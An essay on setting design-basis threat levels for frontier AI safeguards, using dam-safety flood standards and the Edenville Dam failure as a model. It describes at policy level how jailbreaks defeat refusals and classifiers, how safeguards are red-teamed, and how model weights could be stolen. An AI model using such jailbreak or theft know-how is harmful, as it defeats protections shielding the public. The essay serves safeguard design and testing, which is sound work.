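# Setting design-basis threat levels for frontier AI safeguards, with lessons from dam safety

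## What a design basis is and what one for AI would contain

A design basis is the stated load, event or attack that a structure or safeguard must withstand. Dam engineers, nuclear plant operators and aircraft designers all work to requirements of this kind, set by an authority. Developers of advanced AI have no agreed equivalent. They promise to protect their systems against theft and misuse, but often don't state how capable a thief or how persistent a misuser they have in mind.

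### One dam and its flood

California's dam regulator, the Division of Safety of Dams, requires Santa Anita Dam in Los Angeles County to pass the probable maximum flood (PMF), roughly the largest flood reasonably possible at the site, without water running over the top. To comply, the county's public works department hired the engineering firm Stantec, which sized a new spillway (the channel that carries surplus water safely past a dam) for that flood. Stantec's *Santa Anita Dam Spillway Modification* also lists fresh armouring for the slopes below the spillway and replacement flood-control valves among the main works.

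The US Federal Emergency Management Agency's guidance, *Selecting and Accommodating Inflow Design Floods for Dams* (2013), defines the inflow design flood as a whole hydrograph, a curve of inflow over time, because a long flood can overwhelm a reservoir that would survive a short one with the same peak. To size the dam, the engineer runs that curve through a model of the reservoir, usually starting with the water at its normal maximum level. The engineer may count only those gates and outlets that can be relied on to work during such a flood. The design passes if the water stays below the top of the dam with enough margin.

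The requirement specifies the flood a dam must withstand, but not how to achieve this. At Lake Isabella, also in California, the US Army Corps of Engineers raised two dams by 16 feet and added a second spillway with a zigzag wall. The old spillway could pass 50,000 cubic feet per second, and the two together can pass up to 506,000 during the PMF (Reid 2023). This tenfold difference gives some indication of how much the choice of flood affects the amount of construction needed.

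Floods larger than the design flood remain possible. Even a dam that can pass the PMF carries some risk, as FEMA acknowledges, because the estimate rests on limited records and one unprecedented storm can push it up. The risk is more deliberate where the guidance allows a design flood smaller than the PMF because a failure would probably kill nobody. In both cases, the regulator's choice of which floods the engineer must deal with also determines which ones the people downstream will live with, though this is easy to overlook because nobody has to write it down.

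### Models, weights and safeguards

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) uses an industry body's definition, under which such models "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". The models that qualify therefore change as the field advances, so the term is awkward to use in a rule.

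Training a model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model on their own machines and alter it. The research organisation RAND warned in 2024 that a thief who obtained the weights would gain "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them".

Safeguards are measures to prevent misuse of a model or theft of its weights. To prevent misuse, a developer can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, screen prompts and answers with separate programs called classifiers, and close the accounts of people who repeatedly try to misuse the model. A jailbreak is an input that defeats these measures and gets the model to give help it should refuse. Safeguards against theft are computer and physical security measures, such as encryption and limits on which employees can access the weights.

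A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities are dangerous and which safeguards they require. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the model evaluation organisation METR, counted twelve companies with one, the first dating from September 2023. Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude models, still describes its framework as voluntary, though that is less accurate now that California's Senate Bill 53 obliges large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* credits the companies' early frameworks with laying the groundwork for that law and for others in New York and the EU.

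How strong safeguards must be is now a practical question. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models, so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. Any such pause needs a measure of when the safeguards have caught up, which a design basis could supply.

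### Threshold, threat and evidence

AI policies often fail to distinguish between the capability that triggers a duty, the threat the safeguards must withstand, and the evidence that they do. These are easy to separate for a dam. The harm a failure would cause determines how strict the rule is, the design flood is the load the dam must withstand, and the reservoir calculation is the evidence that it does.

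A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards become due. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the company's model Astra had reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Critical finding means that safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the associated risks even while the model is still in development. In August, OpenAI was reportedly rewriting the framework (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The threshold describes what the model can do, but neither it nor the word "sufficiently" specifies how capable an attacker the safeguards must stop.

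The confusion is easy to make because thresholds often mention a person. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology, which METR quotes, concerns a model that gives meaningful help to "novice" actors, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background. The person who defeats the safeguards may not be the novice whom the model helps, because a novice in biology can copy or buy a jailbreak from an expert in jailbreaking. A developer that tested its safeguards only against what novices come up with unaided would miss that case.

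The terms "threat model" and "design-basis threat" are easy to confuse. In these frameworks, a threat model is usually a pathway to catastrophe, such as an AI model helping someone build a biological weapon. A design-basis threat is a written description of the attacker or misuse attempt that safeguards must withstand, so a framework can contain careful threat models without including a design-basis threat.

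Anthropic's older policy put the threshold and the threat in a single passage, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reproduces. If a model had a capability that could greatly increase the number of people able to do a certain kind of damage, the policy required two standards, which "protect against misuse and model-weight theft by non-state adversaries". The phrase "non-state adversaries" describes the threat. It excludes governments but covers both a teenager and a criminal group with millions to spend.

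A test can support claims only about attackers as strong as the ones it simulates. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) gives an example. The company runs a bug bounty that pays outsiders to find jailbreaks, and in February 2026 it conceded that it might one day face misusers more sophisticated than such methods can simulate. It set a goal of developing an internal method at least as good at finding jailbreaks as the hundreds of bounty participants combined, with a focus on chemical and biological weapons. In October it said it had met the goal, after comparing an automated system with the bounties it had run on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September. The comparison is useful evidence about attackers roughly as strong as the participants combined, but it is at best suggestive about state-sponsored teams, which Anthropic also hopes to stay ahead of.

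Capability evaluations don't test safeguards either, so a developer can run hundreds of them and learn nothing about whether a model's protections hold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) at least has a part on Risk Reports and their external review, so readers know where to look for the evidence.

### From "robust" to a named attacker

OpenAI's framework requires "robust and effective safeguards" for models above the High threshold. The commentary site behind AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* approved of the general direction of the misuse safeguards but found it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". Compare an invented clause:

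> The safeguards must stop two computer science graduates who have no biology training, but who have $20,000, thirty days and ordinary paid accounts, from obtaining a usable protocol for any pathogen on the list.

The figures are placeholders, and a real drafter would have to defend each of them. The skill level determines whom the tester hires. The budget limits how much computing power, outside help or ready-made jailbreaks the pair can buy, and the time limit restricts how often they can try. The access limit in this case rules out an employee's login. A tester could recruit two such people and find out within weeks whether the safeguards hold, whereas a developer told only to be "robust" has no clear standard to be tested against. The clause also makes clear that ten specialists with a year to work are beyond the design basis, much as a flood above the PMF is, and whoever signs the rule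 has accepted that risk.

Another way to specify a threat is to list attacks instead of describing an attacker. The research group FAR.AI does this in its *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). To meet its minimal standard, developers must use reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards against a designated set of readily accessible jailbreaks. The standard covers cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Several frontier models did not meet it. Because the set is fixed, the results can be definite, but a pass is little evidence that a model would withstand a new jailbreak.

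Microsoft's framework, in a passage that METR quotes, defends qualitative capability thresholds as more flexible while the understanding of frontier risks is still developing. One could make the same argument for describing threats qualitatively. It is a fair argument against fixing numbers permanently but a weaker one against using numbers at all, since dam engineers revise their flood estimates as records grow and still have a definite flood to design for in the meantime.

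*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier AI, describes the "certification basis" that aircraft designers work to, a set of requirements based partly on a list of things that could go wrong. For example, pilots might become incapacitated, so a flight attendant must have an emergency way into the cockpit. According to the paper, AI's risks are so poorly understood that an attempt to draw up a reliable list for AI would probably fail without much more work on method.

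Nobody can show that a list of threats to an AI system is complete, but a design flood doesn't cover every threat to a dam either. FEMA's guidance deals only with floods, and it warns that spending on flood capacity can create a false sense of safety if a dam is more likely to fail in some other way. A design-basis threat for AI would be similarly limited. It would make one claim about the safeguards checkable but wouldn't change the rest of the risk. It is less clear that a description of a thinking opponent can be as useful as a description of a flood, although nuclear regulators have long relied on one.

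### Theft and misuse

A drafter needs at least two such descriptions, because stealing a model's weights and misusing a deployed model are different tasks. Ee and colleagues make a related distinction between techniques for attacking AI models and techniques for using them to attack others. Jailbreaks involve both, since the misuser first tricks the model and then harms someone else, so a rule works better if it separates threats by the attacker's position relative to the model.

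The misuser is an outsider who uses the developer's public service. Every attempt passes through the developer's systems, so the developer has a chance to notice it, close the account and fix the weakness. AI Lab Watch therefore rates misuse of such models as relatively low-stakes, on the grounds that small incidents will probably come to light before large ones. This argument is more convincing for cyberattacks, which vary widely in scale, than for pathogens, where the first successful attack could be disastrous.

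The thief tries to break in or recruit an insider. After a successful theft, the developer's screening and monitoring no longer apply to the stolen copy, and the developer cannot recall it. Potential thieves are also more varied. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a page by Irregular, the security company that worked with RAND on its study, describes a range from opportunistic criminals to well-funded state operations. The RAND study matches this range with five security levels.

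Some frameworks, including Google DeepMind's, also count the model itself as a possible source of harm. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) likewise treats this danger separately from misuse. The adversaries discussed below are human.

### The drafter's tasks

Writing the requirement involves five tasks, and their order matters. A drafter who starts from the available tests, for example, will tend to specify an attacker the testers already know how to imitate.

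1. Class the model by the harm that its misuse or theft could do. Capability thresholds do part of this work already.
2. Choose the threat for that class, with separate descriptions for theft and for misuse, each covering skill, money, time and access.
3. Specify the test: who plays the attacker, what counts as a failure, and which safeguards the developer may assume are working. The dam engineer's full reservoir and reliable gates are the model to copy.
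4. Decide what happens to models and developers that fall short. Some will on the first day, if FAR.AI's results are any guide.
5. Assign enforcement, which means settling who sets the level, who checks it and who can order a halt. At OpenAI an internal group of company leaders oversees the framework and recommends the safeguards. At Santa Anita the state set the requirement, and the county had to meet it.

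## How dam regulators choose the design flood

Most American regulators classify a dam by how much harm its failure would do, then look up the design flood for that class in a table. FEMA recommends one such table, along with three more laborious methods that can justify a smaller flood. States and other federal agencies don't have to follow FEMA's table, and their classes and floods still vary a good deal. But FEMA explains its choices, including why it rejects some rules that are still common, and people drafting standards in another field can learn more from those explanations than from the floods it recommends.

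### Hazard classes and their floods

A dam's hazard class depends on the harm its failure would do, not on its condition. A dam is high hazard if its failure would probably kill someone, even if it is in perfect repair, and low hazard if the water would flood only its owner's fields. For the two highest classes, FEMA recommends a minimum design flood that applies even if a detailed study supports a smaller one.

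| Hazard class | What failure would probably do | Prescribed design flood | Floor after detailed study |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Kill one or more people | PMF | 0.2% annual flood (500-year) |
| Significant | Kill nobody, but cause economic or environmental loss or cut off vital services | 0.1% annual flood (1,000-year) | 1% annual flood (100-year) |
| Low | Kill nobody and cause small losses, mostly to the owner | 1% annual flood, or a smaller one with a stated justification | None given |

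Only incremental harm counts, meaning the damage a dam's failure adds to what the same flood would have done with the dam intact. The engineer has to consider failure in ordinary conditions as well as during a flood. A dam whose collapse could bring down another dam downstream gets at least the same hazard class as the downstream dam. New building downstream can also raise a dam's class (hazard creep), so FEMA asks designers to allow for reasonably foreseeable development.

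The percentages are annual exceedance probabilities, and they sound smaller than they are. If the years are independent and the climate stays the same, the chance of at least one larger flood in *n* years is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

where *p* is the annual probability. Over 50 years, this comes to about 39% for the 1% flood and 4.9% for the 0.1% flood. A low-hazard dam built to the table therefore has a good chance of meeting a flood it cannot pass. FEMA can live with this because the owner would bear most of the loss.

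FEMA's stated reason for the 0.1% figure for significant-hazard dams is that engineers generally regard the 1,000-year flood, which has a 0.1% chance of occurring in any year, as the rarest they can credibly estimate by extending regional records of rainfall or streamflow. The figure therefore depends less on the harm a dam failure would cause than one might expect.

The FEMA table is also coarse at the top. It requires every dam whose failure is expected to kill at least one person to pass the PMF, whether the dam is above a single farmhouse or a city.

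### From old storms to a PMF

No river has a record long enough to show its largest possible flood, so engineers start with rainfall. The probable maximum precipitation (PMP) is traditionally defined as the greatest depth of rain physically possible for a given duration, storm area, location and time of year. Meteorologists estimate it by calculating how much rain past storms would have produced if they had carried more moisture and occurred at the dam.

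Estimates of probable maximum precipitation can draw on improvised measurements. *Modernizing Probable Maximum Precipitation Estimation* (2024), a study by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, describes a storm at Smethport, Pennsylvania, in July 1942 that dropped 780 mm of rain in four and a half hours. The area had no conventional rain gauges, so surveyors collected more than 400 readings from whatever containers had caught the rain, including the mason jar that gave the record figure.

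Moisture maximisation scales up a storm's rainfall to match the most water vapour the air could have held, assuming that rainfall rises in proportion to the available moisture. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a storm dropped 500 mm of rain while the air held 50 mm of water vapour. If the air there could have held 60 mm, the meteorologist multiplies the rainfall by 60/50 and gets 600 mm. Transposition then moves the storm to the dam's catchment, provided the climate and terrain are similar enough for it to have happened there. If the air over the catchment could hold at most 54 mm, the meteorologist multiplies the original 500 mm by 54/50 instead and gets 540 mm.

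The meteorologist repeats this for every suitable storm, over a range of durations and areas, and draws an envelope, a curve that passes over the highest values. Different storms may set the six-hour and three-day figures. Engineers then use a model of the catchment to calculate the flood this rain would produce, which is the PMF. They often start with a unit hydrograph, the flood that one inch of runoff would produce, and scale it up to match the storm.

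Most engineers don't have to estimate PMP themselves, because the National Weather Service published values for most of the country in a series of reports between 1963 and 1999. These values depend heavily on judgement, particularly about how far from its actual location a storm could have struck. According to the National Academies, PMP estimates for much of the eastern United States depend strongly on where meteorologists think the Smethport storm could have struck. In a US Army Corps of Engineers oral history, a speaker recalls the Weather Service arguing over this with the Bureau of Reclamation, a federal agency that owns dams across the western states. Someone who assumed that storms couldn't have struck far from where they did could conclude that an area with no big storm on record had little potential for one. The speaker considered this a big reason the Corps' PMFs were much larger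 than the Bureau's.

Observations and models have not supported the assumptions behind moisture maximisation, and the National Academies' committee regards it as a plausible safety factor without a solid scientific foundation. Two competent agencies can therefore calculate different PMFs for the same dam, so a regulator who requires the PMF also needs to specify whose method to use.

### Three ways to justify a smaller flood

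FEMA gives no cost estimates for its alternatives to the table, but all of them require more analysis from the owner and more expertise from the regulator.

A **site-specific precipitation study** recalculates the PMP for one catchment, using newer storms, radar data and local terrain. The Weather Service's published values tend to be the largest across a broad region, so the new figure is often 5% to 25% lower. Some studies have cut it by more than half, and a few have raised it slightly. The dam must still pass its PMF, but that flood is now calculated from better evidence. FEMA warns that no industry standard exists for these studies and that many agencies lack the resources to review them. In those cases, the owner can hire an independent panel. Review matters because the owner pays for the study and could avoid the cost of a bigger spillway if the estimate falls.

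**Incremental consequence analysis** looks for the flood above which the dam's failure would make no real difference. The engineer models each flood twice, once with the dam holding and once with it failing, and compares the results downstream. Here is an invented dam above a village, with depths measured at the lowest occupied house:

| Peak inflow (m³/s) | Depth if the dam holds (m) | Depth if it fails (m) | Difference (m) |
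|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (PMF) | 5.0 | 5.1 | 0.1 |
| 800 | 4.2 | 4.4 | 0.2 |
| 600 | 3.2 | 3.5 | 0.3 |
| 500 | 2.6 | 3.4 | 0.8 |
| 250 (0.2% annual flood) | 0.7 | 2.9 | 2.2 |

Suppose the regulator treats a difference of 0.3 metres or less as negligible. The engineer starts at the PMF and works down until dam failure would make more than a negligible difference, which happens just below 600 cubic metres per second. The design flood is therefore 600 cubic metres per second, which is 40% smaller than the PMF and still well above the floor. In any larger flood, the house is under more than three metres of water whether or not the dam holds. The ASDSO Dam Safety Toolbox's *Incremental Damage Analysis*, from the association of state dam regulators, describes working upward instead, from a full reservoir and normal river flow.

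The design flood depends on what counts as negligible, which FEMA says engineers debate a good deal. If the regulator in this example had drawn the line at 0.1 metres, the dam would have needed to pass a flood of between 800 and 1,000. The design flood might also rise if a clinic were later built on higher ground that only the failure wave could reach, so FEMA wants the analysis reviewed periodically.

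FEMA also specifies comparing what happens if the dam holds with what happens if it fails, and advises against comparing the valley with and without a dam. People may have settled on the floodplain because the dam was there. An owner who used the undammed valley as the baseline could assume those people would have been flooded anyway and take credit for protecting them.

*Incremental Damage Analysis* (Pearce, 2003) describes the procedure as a possible way to justify a smaller spillway than regulators would normally require. The reasoning is that owners shouldn't be held responsible for damage the storm would have done anyway. This seems fair to the owner, but it also means that the worse the natural flooding, the less the dam has to withstand. AI policy uses a similar idea called marginal risk, which is the harm a model adds beyond what people could already do without it.

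**Risk-informed selection** is the most demanding method. Analysts estimate how often floods of each size occur, list the ways the dam could fail in those floods, and estimate the probability and death toll of each failure. They then choose a design flood that keeps the total risk within a tolerable limit. Columbia Water Center reports that USACE typically spends over two years and considerable money studying a single dam in detail. Few state agencies could do this for hundreds of dams. FEMA again suggests independent reviewers where the regulator lacks the training to check the work.

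The floors apply to both incremental and risk-informed studies. At the floor for a high-hazard dam, the chance of a larger flood within 50 years is about 9.5%. That would be alarming for a dam above a town if the owner didn't have to justify it. The study has to show that failure in a larger flood would add little harm, or that the risk is tolerable for some other reason.

### Why size and percentages make poor rules

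Many states wrote into law a classification that USACE had used to screen thousands of dams quickly during a national inspection programme between 1978 and 1981. It combined a dam's height and storage with the damage the dam could do, much like one that USACE engineer Franklin Snyder had proposed in 1964. Some states have never updated their rules.

FEMA wants regulators to stop using a dam's size to choose its design flood. Size was a stand-in for harm when better data were unavailable, but it can lead to a weaker requirement for a small dam above a crowded neighbourhood than for a huge one in the wilderness. FEMA concedes that size classes protected some owners from hazard creep, the rise in hazard as people move in below a dam, because the dam's size stays the same. It prefers to address hazard creep by forecasting development.

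Regulators often prescribe a fraction of the probable maximum flood (PMF), especially for significant-hazard dams. Michigan's half-PMF rule is one example. Others use a formula that combines the PMF with a flood of a given frequency, such as the 100-year flood plus a fraction of the gap between it and the PMF. A committee of the American Society of Civil Engineers, which FEMA quotes, pointed out in 1988 that a probable maximum precipitation (PMP) storm is more probable in some parts of the country than in others. A rule that applies the same percentage everywhere therefore provides an unknown level of safety. To take invented figures, half the PMF might be a 500-year flood in one state and a 20,000-year flood in another. Two dams built to that rule would then differ fortyfold in their annual chance of a flood larger than they were designed for.

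### Fixed standards against calculated risk

The first federal guidelines, in 1979, called for a design flood with "virtually no chance of being exceeded" wherever failure could kill people or cause major damage. Many engineers took this to mean the probable maximum flood (PMF). USACE (1996) described the standard's working assumption as, in effect, "zero-risk".

Critics objected to the cost of upgrading dams for the PMF, a very rare flood, which uses money that could otherwise go to repairs such as fixing a leaking foundation. Federal inspections had found many high-hazard dams unable to pass the PMF, and Lave, Resendiz-Carrillo and Mcmichael (1990), in *Safety goals for high-hazard dams*, estimated the cost of upgrading them at $10 billion or more. They argued that the standard was stricter than those for other causes of dam failure, and stricter than those for other structures facing wind,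 earthquakes or storm surges. Wayne Graham of the Bureau of Reclamation made a similar case in Water Power Magazine's *Placing risks in perspective*, asking whether modifying dams for the PMF was a wise use of resources.

Upgrading a dam can increase the danger downstream. A wider spillway may release more water in ordinary floods, and a taller dam releases a bigger wave if it fails. FEMA mentions both possibilities and asks regulators to use judgment when applying its table.

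A fixed standard, however, is easy to apply and explain, and anyone can see which dams meet it. Risk analysis requires probabilities for floods far outside the historical record. Most state regulators have kept fixed standards, while the Bureau has used risk as its main framework since about 1995.

The Bureau of Reclamation's *Public Protection Guidelines* (2022) set out its method. Analysts list the ways a dam could fail, including those that have nothing to do with floods, and estimate for each an annual probability and a number of deaths. Multiplying the two and adding up the results gives the annualised life loss, the average number of deaths per year to expect from the dam:

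annualised life loss = Σ (annual probability of failure mode *i* × deaths from failure mode *i*)

The Bureau compares each dam with a line on a chart of annual failure probability against deaths. For failures that would kill up to ten people, the line is at 1 in 10,000. Beyond ten deaths, it follows an annualised life loss (probability multiplied by deaths) of 0.001, so it falls to 1 in 100,000 for a hundred deaths. It levels off at 1 in a million, where the Bureau considers further spending on a single dam uneconomic. Unlike FEMA's table, the chart distinguishes a dam that threatens a farmhouse from one that threatens a city.

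Suppose a hypothetical dam has a 1 in 50,000 annual chance of failing by overtopping, which would kill 50 people, and a 1 in 20,000 annual chance of failing by internal erosion, which would kill 12. Its total annual failure probability is 7 in 100,000, below the 1 in 10,000 threshold. But its annualised life loss is 0.001 plus 0.0006, or 0.0016, which exceeds the threshold for life loss. A bigger spillway could at best reduce this to 0.0006, because the remaining risk comes from internal erosion, which a design-flood standard doesn't address.

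If overtopping were the only way a dam could fail, and every flood above the design flood destroyed it, the line would determine the design flood. A dam that could kill ten people would need to pass the 10,000-year flood, and one that could kill a hundred would need to pass the 100,000-year flood. Both are far beyond the 1,000-year limit of ordinary flood statistics. The Bureau has extended its estimates by combining regional data with geological traces of ancient floods, but the uncertainty is still large.

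The Bureau justifies the figure of 1 in 10,000 by comparing it with an average American's chance of dying in a given year, which was about 0.009 in 2019, or 90 times higher. That average includes the very old, so the comparison is less reassuring for a child who lives below the dam.

The Bureau bases its decision on a dam safety case, a written argument in which its technical staff consider the risk estimate alongside the dam's design, condition and performance. The case can justify leaving a dam above the line as it is, or repairing one below it. Staff should also look for cheap improvements wherever the dam sits on the chart, under the principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Rebuilding a spillway to cut the annual failure probability from 2 in 10 million to 1 in 10 million would not qualify.

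Designers may not use a low risk estimate to remove standard safety features just to save money, which the Bureau of Reclamation calls "a misuse of risk analysis". This restriction is particularly relevant to anyone who wants to copy the method. Risk analysis can add to the design standards, but departing from them needs a practical justification. The Bureau's *Public Protection Guidelines Rationale* explains that it also avoided calling its guidelines "tolerable risk criteria" because it wanted to emphasise managing risk over tolerating it.

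USACE has also moved toward risk-informed design. In 2013, according to FEMA, its policy still prohibited choosing a design flood by risk analysis. USACE's *Interim Approach for Risk-Informed Designs for Dam and Levee Projects* (2022) makes meeting tolerable-risk guidelines the goal for decisions about life safety.

Australia adopted a risk-based approach earlier. Its National Committee on Large Dams issued guidelines on acceptable flood capacity in 2000 and on risk assessment in 2003. It also brought into dam safety the principle that risks should be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), which came from British regulation of hazardous industries. American agencies now use versions of the principle but have no agreed definition, partly because its relationship to US liability law is unsettled.

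### Rainfall without a known ceiling

The PMF standard assumes there is a limit to how much rain can fall. The National Academies' committee found no compelling physical or statistical case for such a limit, and noted that real storms have exceeded PMP estimates. It cited rough assessments that put the annual chance of exceeding current estimates between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10 million.

The engineers' objection to half the probable maximum flood (PMF), that its probability varies from dam to dam, also applies to the full PMF. The 1988 committee thought this variation was no major concern as long as the PMF marked a probable upper limit to flooding. If there is no known limit, the PMF is just another rare flood, and two dams that can both withstand it may differ a thousandfold in their chance of facing a larger one.

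The committee proposed redefining the probable maximum precipitation (PMP) as a depth of rain with "an extremely low annual probability of being exceeded" for a specified climate period. Someone then has to choose that probability. The country has more than 16,000 high-hazard dams, and the committee calculated that if the probability were 1 in 10,000 for every one of them, roughly two a year would be subject to catastrophic failure, which society would probably not accept.

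The Bureau of Reclamation uses the same annual probability of 1 in 10,000 for failures that would kill up to ten people. It has about 360 dams and dikes in the upper two hazard classes, so even if all of them had that probability of failing, it would expect a failure only about once in 28 years. A whole country has more dams and would expect failures more often, possibly too often to tolerate, so whoever sets the level needs to know how many structures it will cover.

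The committee wants NOAA, the federal agency that includes the Weather Service, to estimate the probability of such rare rainfall by running large sets of detailed climate simulations. Historical records cover only decades to about a century, while these storms may come once in 10,000 to 10 million years. The committee expected the method to become feasible within a decade but warned that short, intense storms over small areas would be the hardest to simulate. Half of the high-hazard dams have catchments smaller than 20 square kilometres, where such storms matter most.

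It also raised the concern that a sudden jump in the estimates would undermine confidence in them. It therefore suggested first updating the old method with better storm data and adjustments for climate change, then using the simulations to estimate how rare the updated values are. That would help the agencies choose the official probability. The new standard would be more explicit than the old one but would partly inherit its level of protection.

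Progress since then has been slow. The law, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Title 15, §8562*, requires NOAA to publish guidance within two years of the study and calls for a plan to update the national estimates within six, which puts the deadlines in 2026 and 2030. Mahoney's *Project Updates* (October 2026) reported that NOAA had put 40 extreme storms in a public library and expected its first complete simulations in early to mid 2027. A working group had yet to define PMP, and its plan was still a draft. Some of the project's staff had left when their funding ended with the 2026 fiscal year, and NOAA had earlier said it was unclear what money would replace it.

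Some states have gone ahead with their own studies of probable maximum precipitation (PMP). Nebraska adopted a statewide study years ago, and VLWA's *Stacking the Storms* describes newer ones in Virginia, Pennsylvania and Maryland. Elsewhere, engineers still use PMP values that NOAA's *Learning from the past* describes as decades old and in need of updating because extreme rainfall has become more frequent and severe.

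## How Edenville Dam failed with its deficiency on record

A regulator can choose a suitable design flood but be unable to get the spillway built. For about three decades, Edenville Dam in central Michigan was subject to the strictest standard in FEMA's table and never met it. The owners, their engineers and the regulator all knew its spillways could not pass the PMF. On 19 May 2020 the dam collapsed in a much smaller flood, and the water it released destroyed Sanford Dam downstream.

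The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which licenses private hydropower dams, hired five independent engineers to find out why the dam failed. France, Alvi and colleagues (2022), in *Investigation of Failures of Edenville and Sanford Dams*, concluded that the failures were foreseeable and preventable. They declined to blame any one party, because they thought everyone involved had acted rationally given their incentives. A federal court later judged the man who ran the dam more harshly.

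### Four decades of notice

Edenville was the third of four 1920s hydropower dams in a row on the Tittabawassee River. It had more than a mile of earth embankment and two concrete spillways, each with three gates. In 1978 a federal safety inspection put the PMF at 125,500 cubic feet per second and the spillways' capacity at about 29,000. Later consultants' estimates of the PMF varied widely, but even a low estimate of 56,200 in 1991 was about twice what the spillways could pass. In 2013 another firm used incremental consequence analysis to see whether a smaller design flood would do, and found that the dam needed to pass the full PMF.

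FERC told the owner in January 1999 that spillway capacity was its primary concern. FERC's *Order Revoking License* (2018) sets out the deadlines that followed:

| FERC's decision | Deadline for finished spillway work | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| June 2002 | End of 2006 | The licence passed in 2004 to a company later renamed Boyce Hydro, which proposed a new plan |
| November 2007 | December 2008 | The company filed drawings that FERC called "patently deficient" |
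| November 2008 | October 2009 | The company said it had no money and could not borrow |
| February 2009 | Three years of work from June 2010 | No significant progress |
| February 2014 | End of 2015, for smaller interim spillways | No progress |
| December 2014 | November 2015 and December 2016 | The company missed both dates and still had not filed complete plans in 2018 |

Between December 2005 and April 2015, the company, FERC's staff and a board of independent engineers met 13 times about the spillways. Most of the extensions look reasonable individually. For example, a new study might have reduced the PMF, and it made sense to avoid building a badly designed spillway. But the people downstream remained at risk throughout, and nobody had to consider the total delay when granting an extension.

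The full upgrade would have cost roughly $5 million to $10 million. According to France and colleagues, who relied on the company's unaudited figures, the four dams together brought in about $2 million a year. Average annual net income was between $68,000 and $380,000, depending on how one counts improvements. Even at the higher figure, the cheapest version would have taken 13 years of net income. The investigators therefore believed the owners' claim that they couldn't afford the upgrade.

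FERC held that owners had to comply whatever their finances. It usually checked an owner's ability to pay only when granting or transferring a licence. It had granted Edenville's licence in 1998 and transferred it in 2004, when the dam's deficiency was already known.

By 2017 the problems went beyond the spillways. FERC's *Compliance Order* (2017) listed seven kinds of violation, including unauthorised repairs to the dam. In November 2017 FERC ordered the company to stop generating power, but a court suspended the order. FERC revoked the licence on 10 September 2018, the first time it had done so mainly because of inadequate spillway capacity.

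### Michigan and the half-PMF rule

Oversight passed by default to Michigan's environment department (EGLE). Michigan required a high-hazard dam of Edenville's height, about 50 feet at its tallest point, to pass half the PMF, and a dam under 40 feet to pass only the 200-year flood.

Michigan's "half the PMF" requirement was lower than it sounds, because the state's regulators define it as the flood from half the probable maximum precipitation. The ground absorbs some of the rain in either case, so halving the rain cuts the flood by more than half. As an invented example, if the ground absorbs 4 inches, a 20-inch rainfall leaves 16 inches of runoff, while a 10-inch rainfall leaves only 6, or 38% as much. At Edenville, the state's design flood was about 40% of the PMF, so the dam's legal requirement fell by more than half in a day, while its chance of overtopping stayed about the same.

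In January 2019 Boyce Hydro sent the state a memorandum from its consultant, who calculated that the dam could pass half the probable maximum flood (PMF) with 0.7 feet to spare. The state's environment department, EGLE, doubted this, partly because the calculation assumed that operators could lift the gates clear of the water. It took until February 2020 to establish that the dam did not meet even the weaker, half-PMF rule. The department had also told the company in 2018 to analyse the dam's structural integrity, but Landers (2022) notes that the company had reported no findings by the time the dam failed.

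### The flood of May 2020

The rain that fell from 17 to 19 May was heavy, but France and colleagues estimated that the area should expect that much every 25 to 50 years. Yet it produced a flood with a return period of 100 to 200 years. More than a week of freezing nights had probably left some of the ground frozen, and two days of moderate rain had then saturated the soil above the frost. About 35% of the May storm's rain ran off into the rivers. In a bigger storm in September 1986, only about 12% ran off, and the lake rose half a foot.

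The operators opened the gates about 7 feet, but the gates had to open at least 10 feet to clear the water. At the level the lake eventually reached, the partly open gates reduced the outflow by about 27%. The original hoists couldn't lift the gates any further. Boyce Hydro had built a supplementary frame that could, but after a test in 2019 engineers advised against using it because it might injure the operators or damage the gates.

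The company had already improved the hoists at its other three dams, and it planned to install better ones at Edenville in late 2020 for several hundred thousand dollars. The investigators thought it had probably put off the work because the planned spillway upgrade would have made new hoists redundant. If so, the company delayed a much cheaper improvement because it planned to meet the full standard later. Fully open gates would have lowered the lake by about a foot, which might or might not have saved the dam.

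At about 5:35 p.m. on 19 May, a section of the eastern embankment 40 to 80 feet wide collapsed in less than ten seconds. The lake was 5.5 feet above its normal level and 3 feet above the record set in 1929, but still at least a foot below the top of the dam. A local resident's video of the collapse is the main reason the investigators could identify the cause. Without it, people might have assumed that water had run over the top.

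The cause was static liquefaction, a sudden loss of strength in loose, waterlogged sand. If something disturbs such sand, the grains begin to settle closer together. The water between them can't escape quickly enough, so it takes up weight that the grains had been carrying, and the sand starts to flow. This can happen without shaking, though engineers usually associate it with earthquakes. The investigators couldn't say exactly what triggered it at Edenville, but the record lake level almost certainly contributed.

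Water from Wixom Lake, the reservoir behind Edenville, overtopped Sanford Dam, which began to breach almost three hours later. Nobody died, and Midland County's emergency manager, uneasy about the dam operator's reports, had begun evacuations the night before. Under one reading of the official emergency plan, the county would have waited until Edenville failed to evacuate people. Downstream owners lost more than $200 million in property, although the flood would have caused some of that damage even if the dams had held.

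### An embankment nobody had analysed

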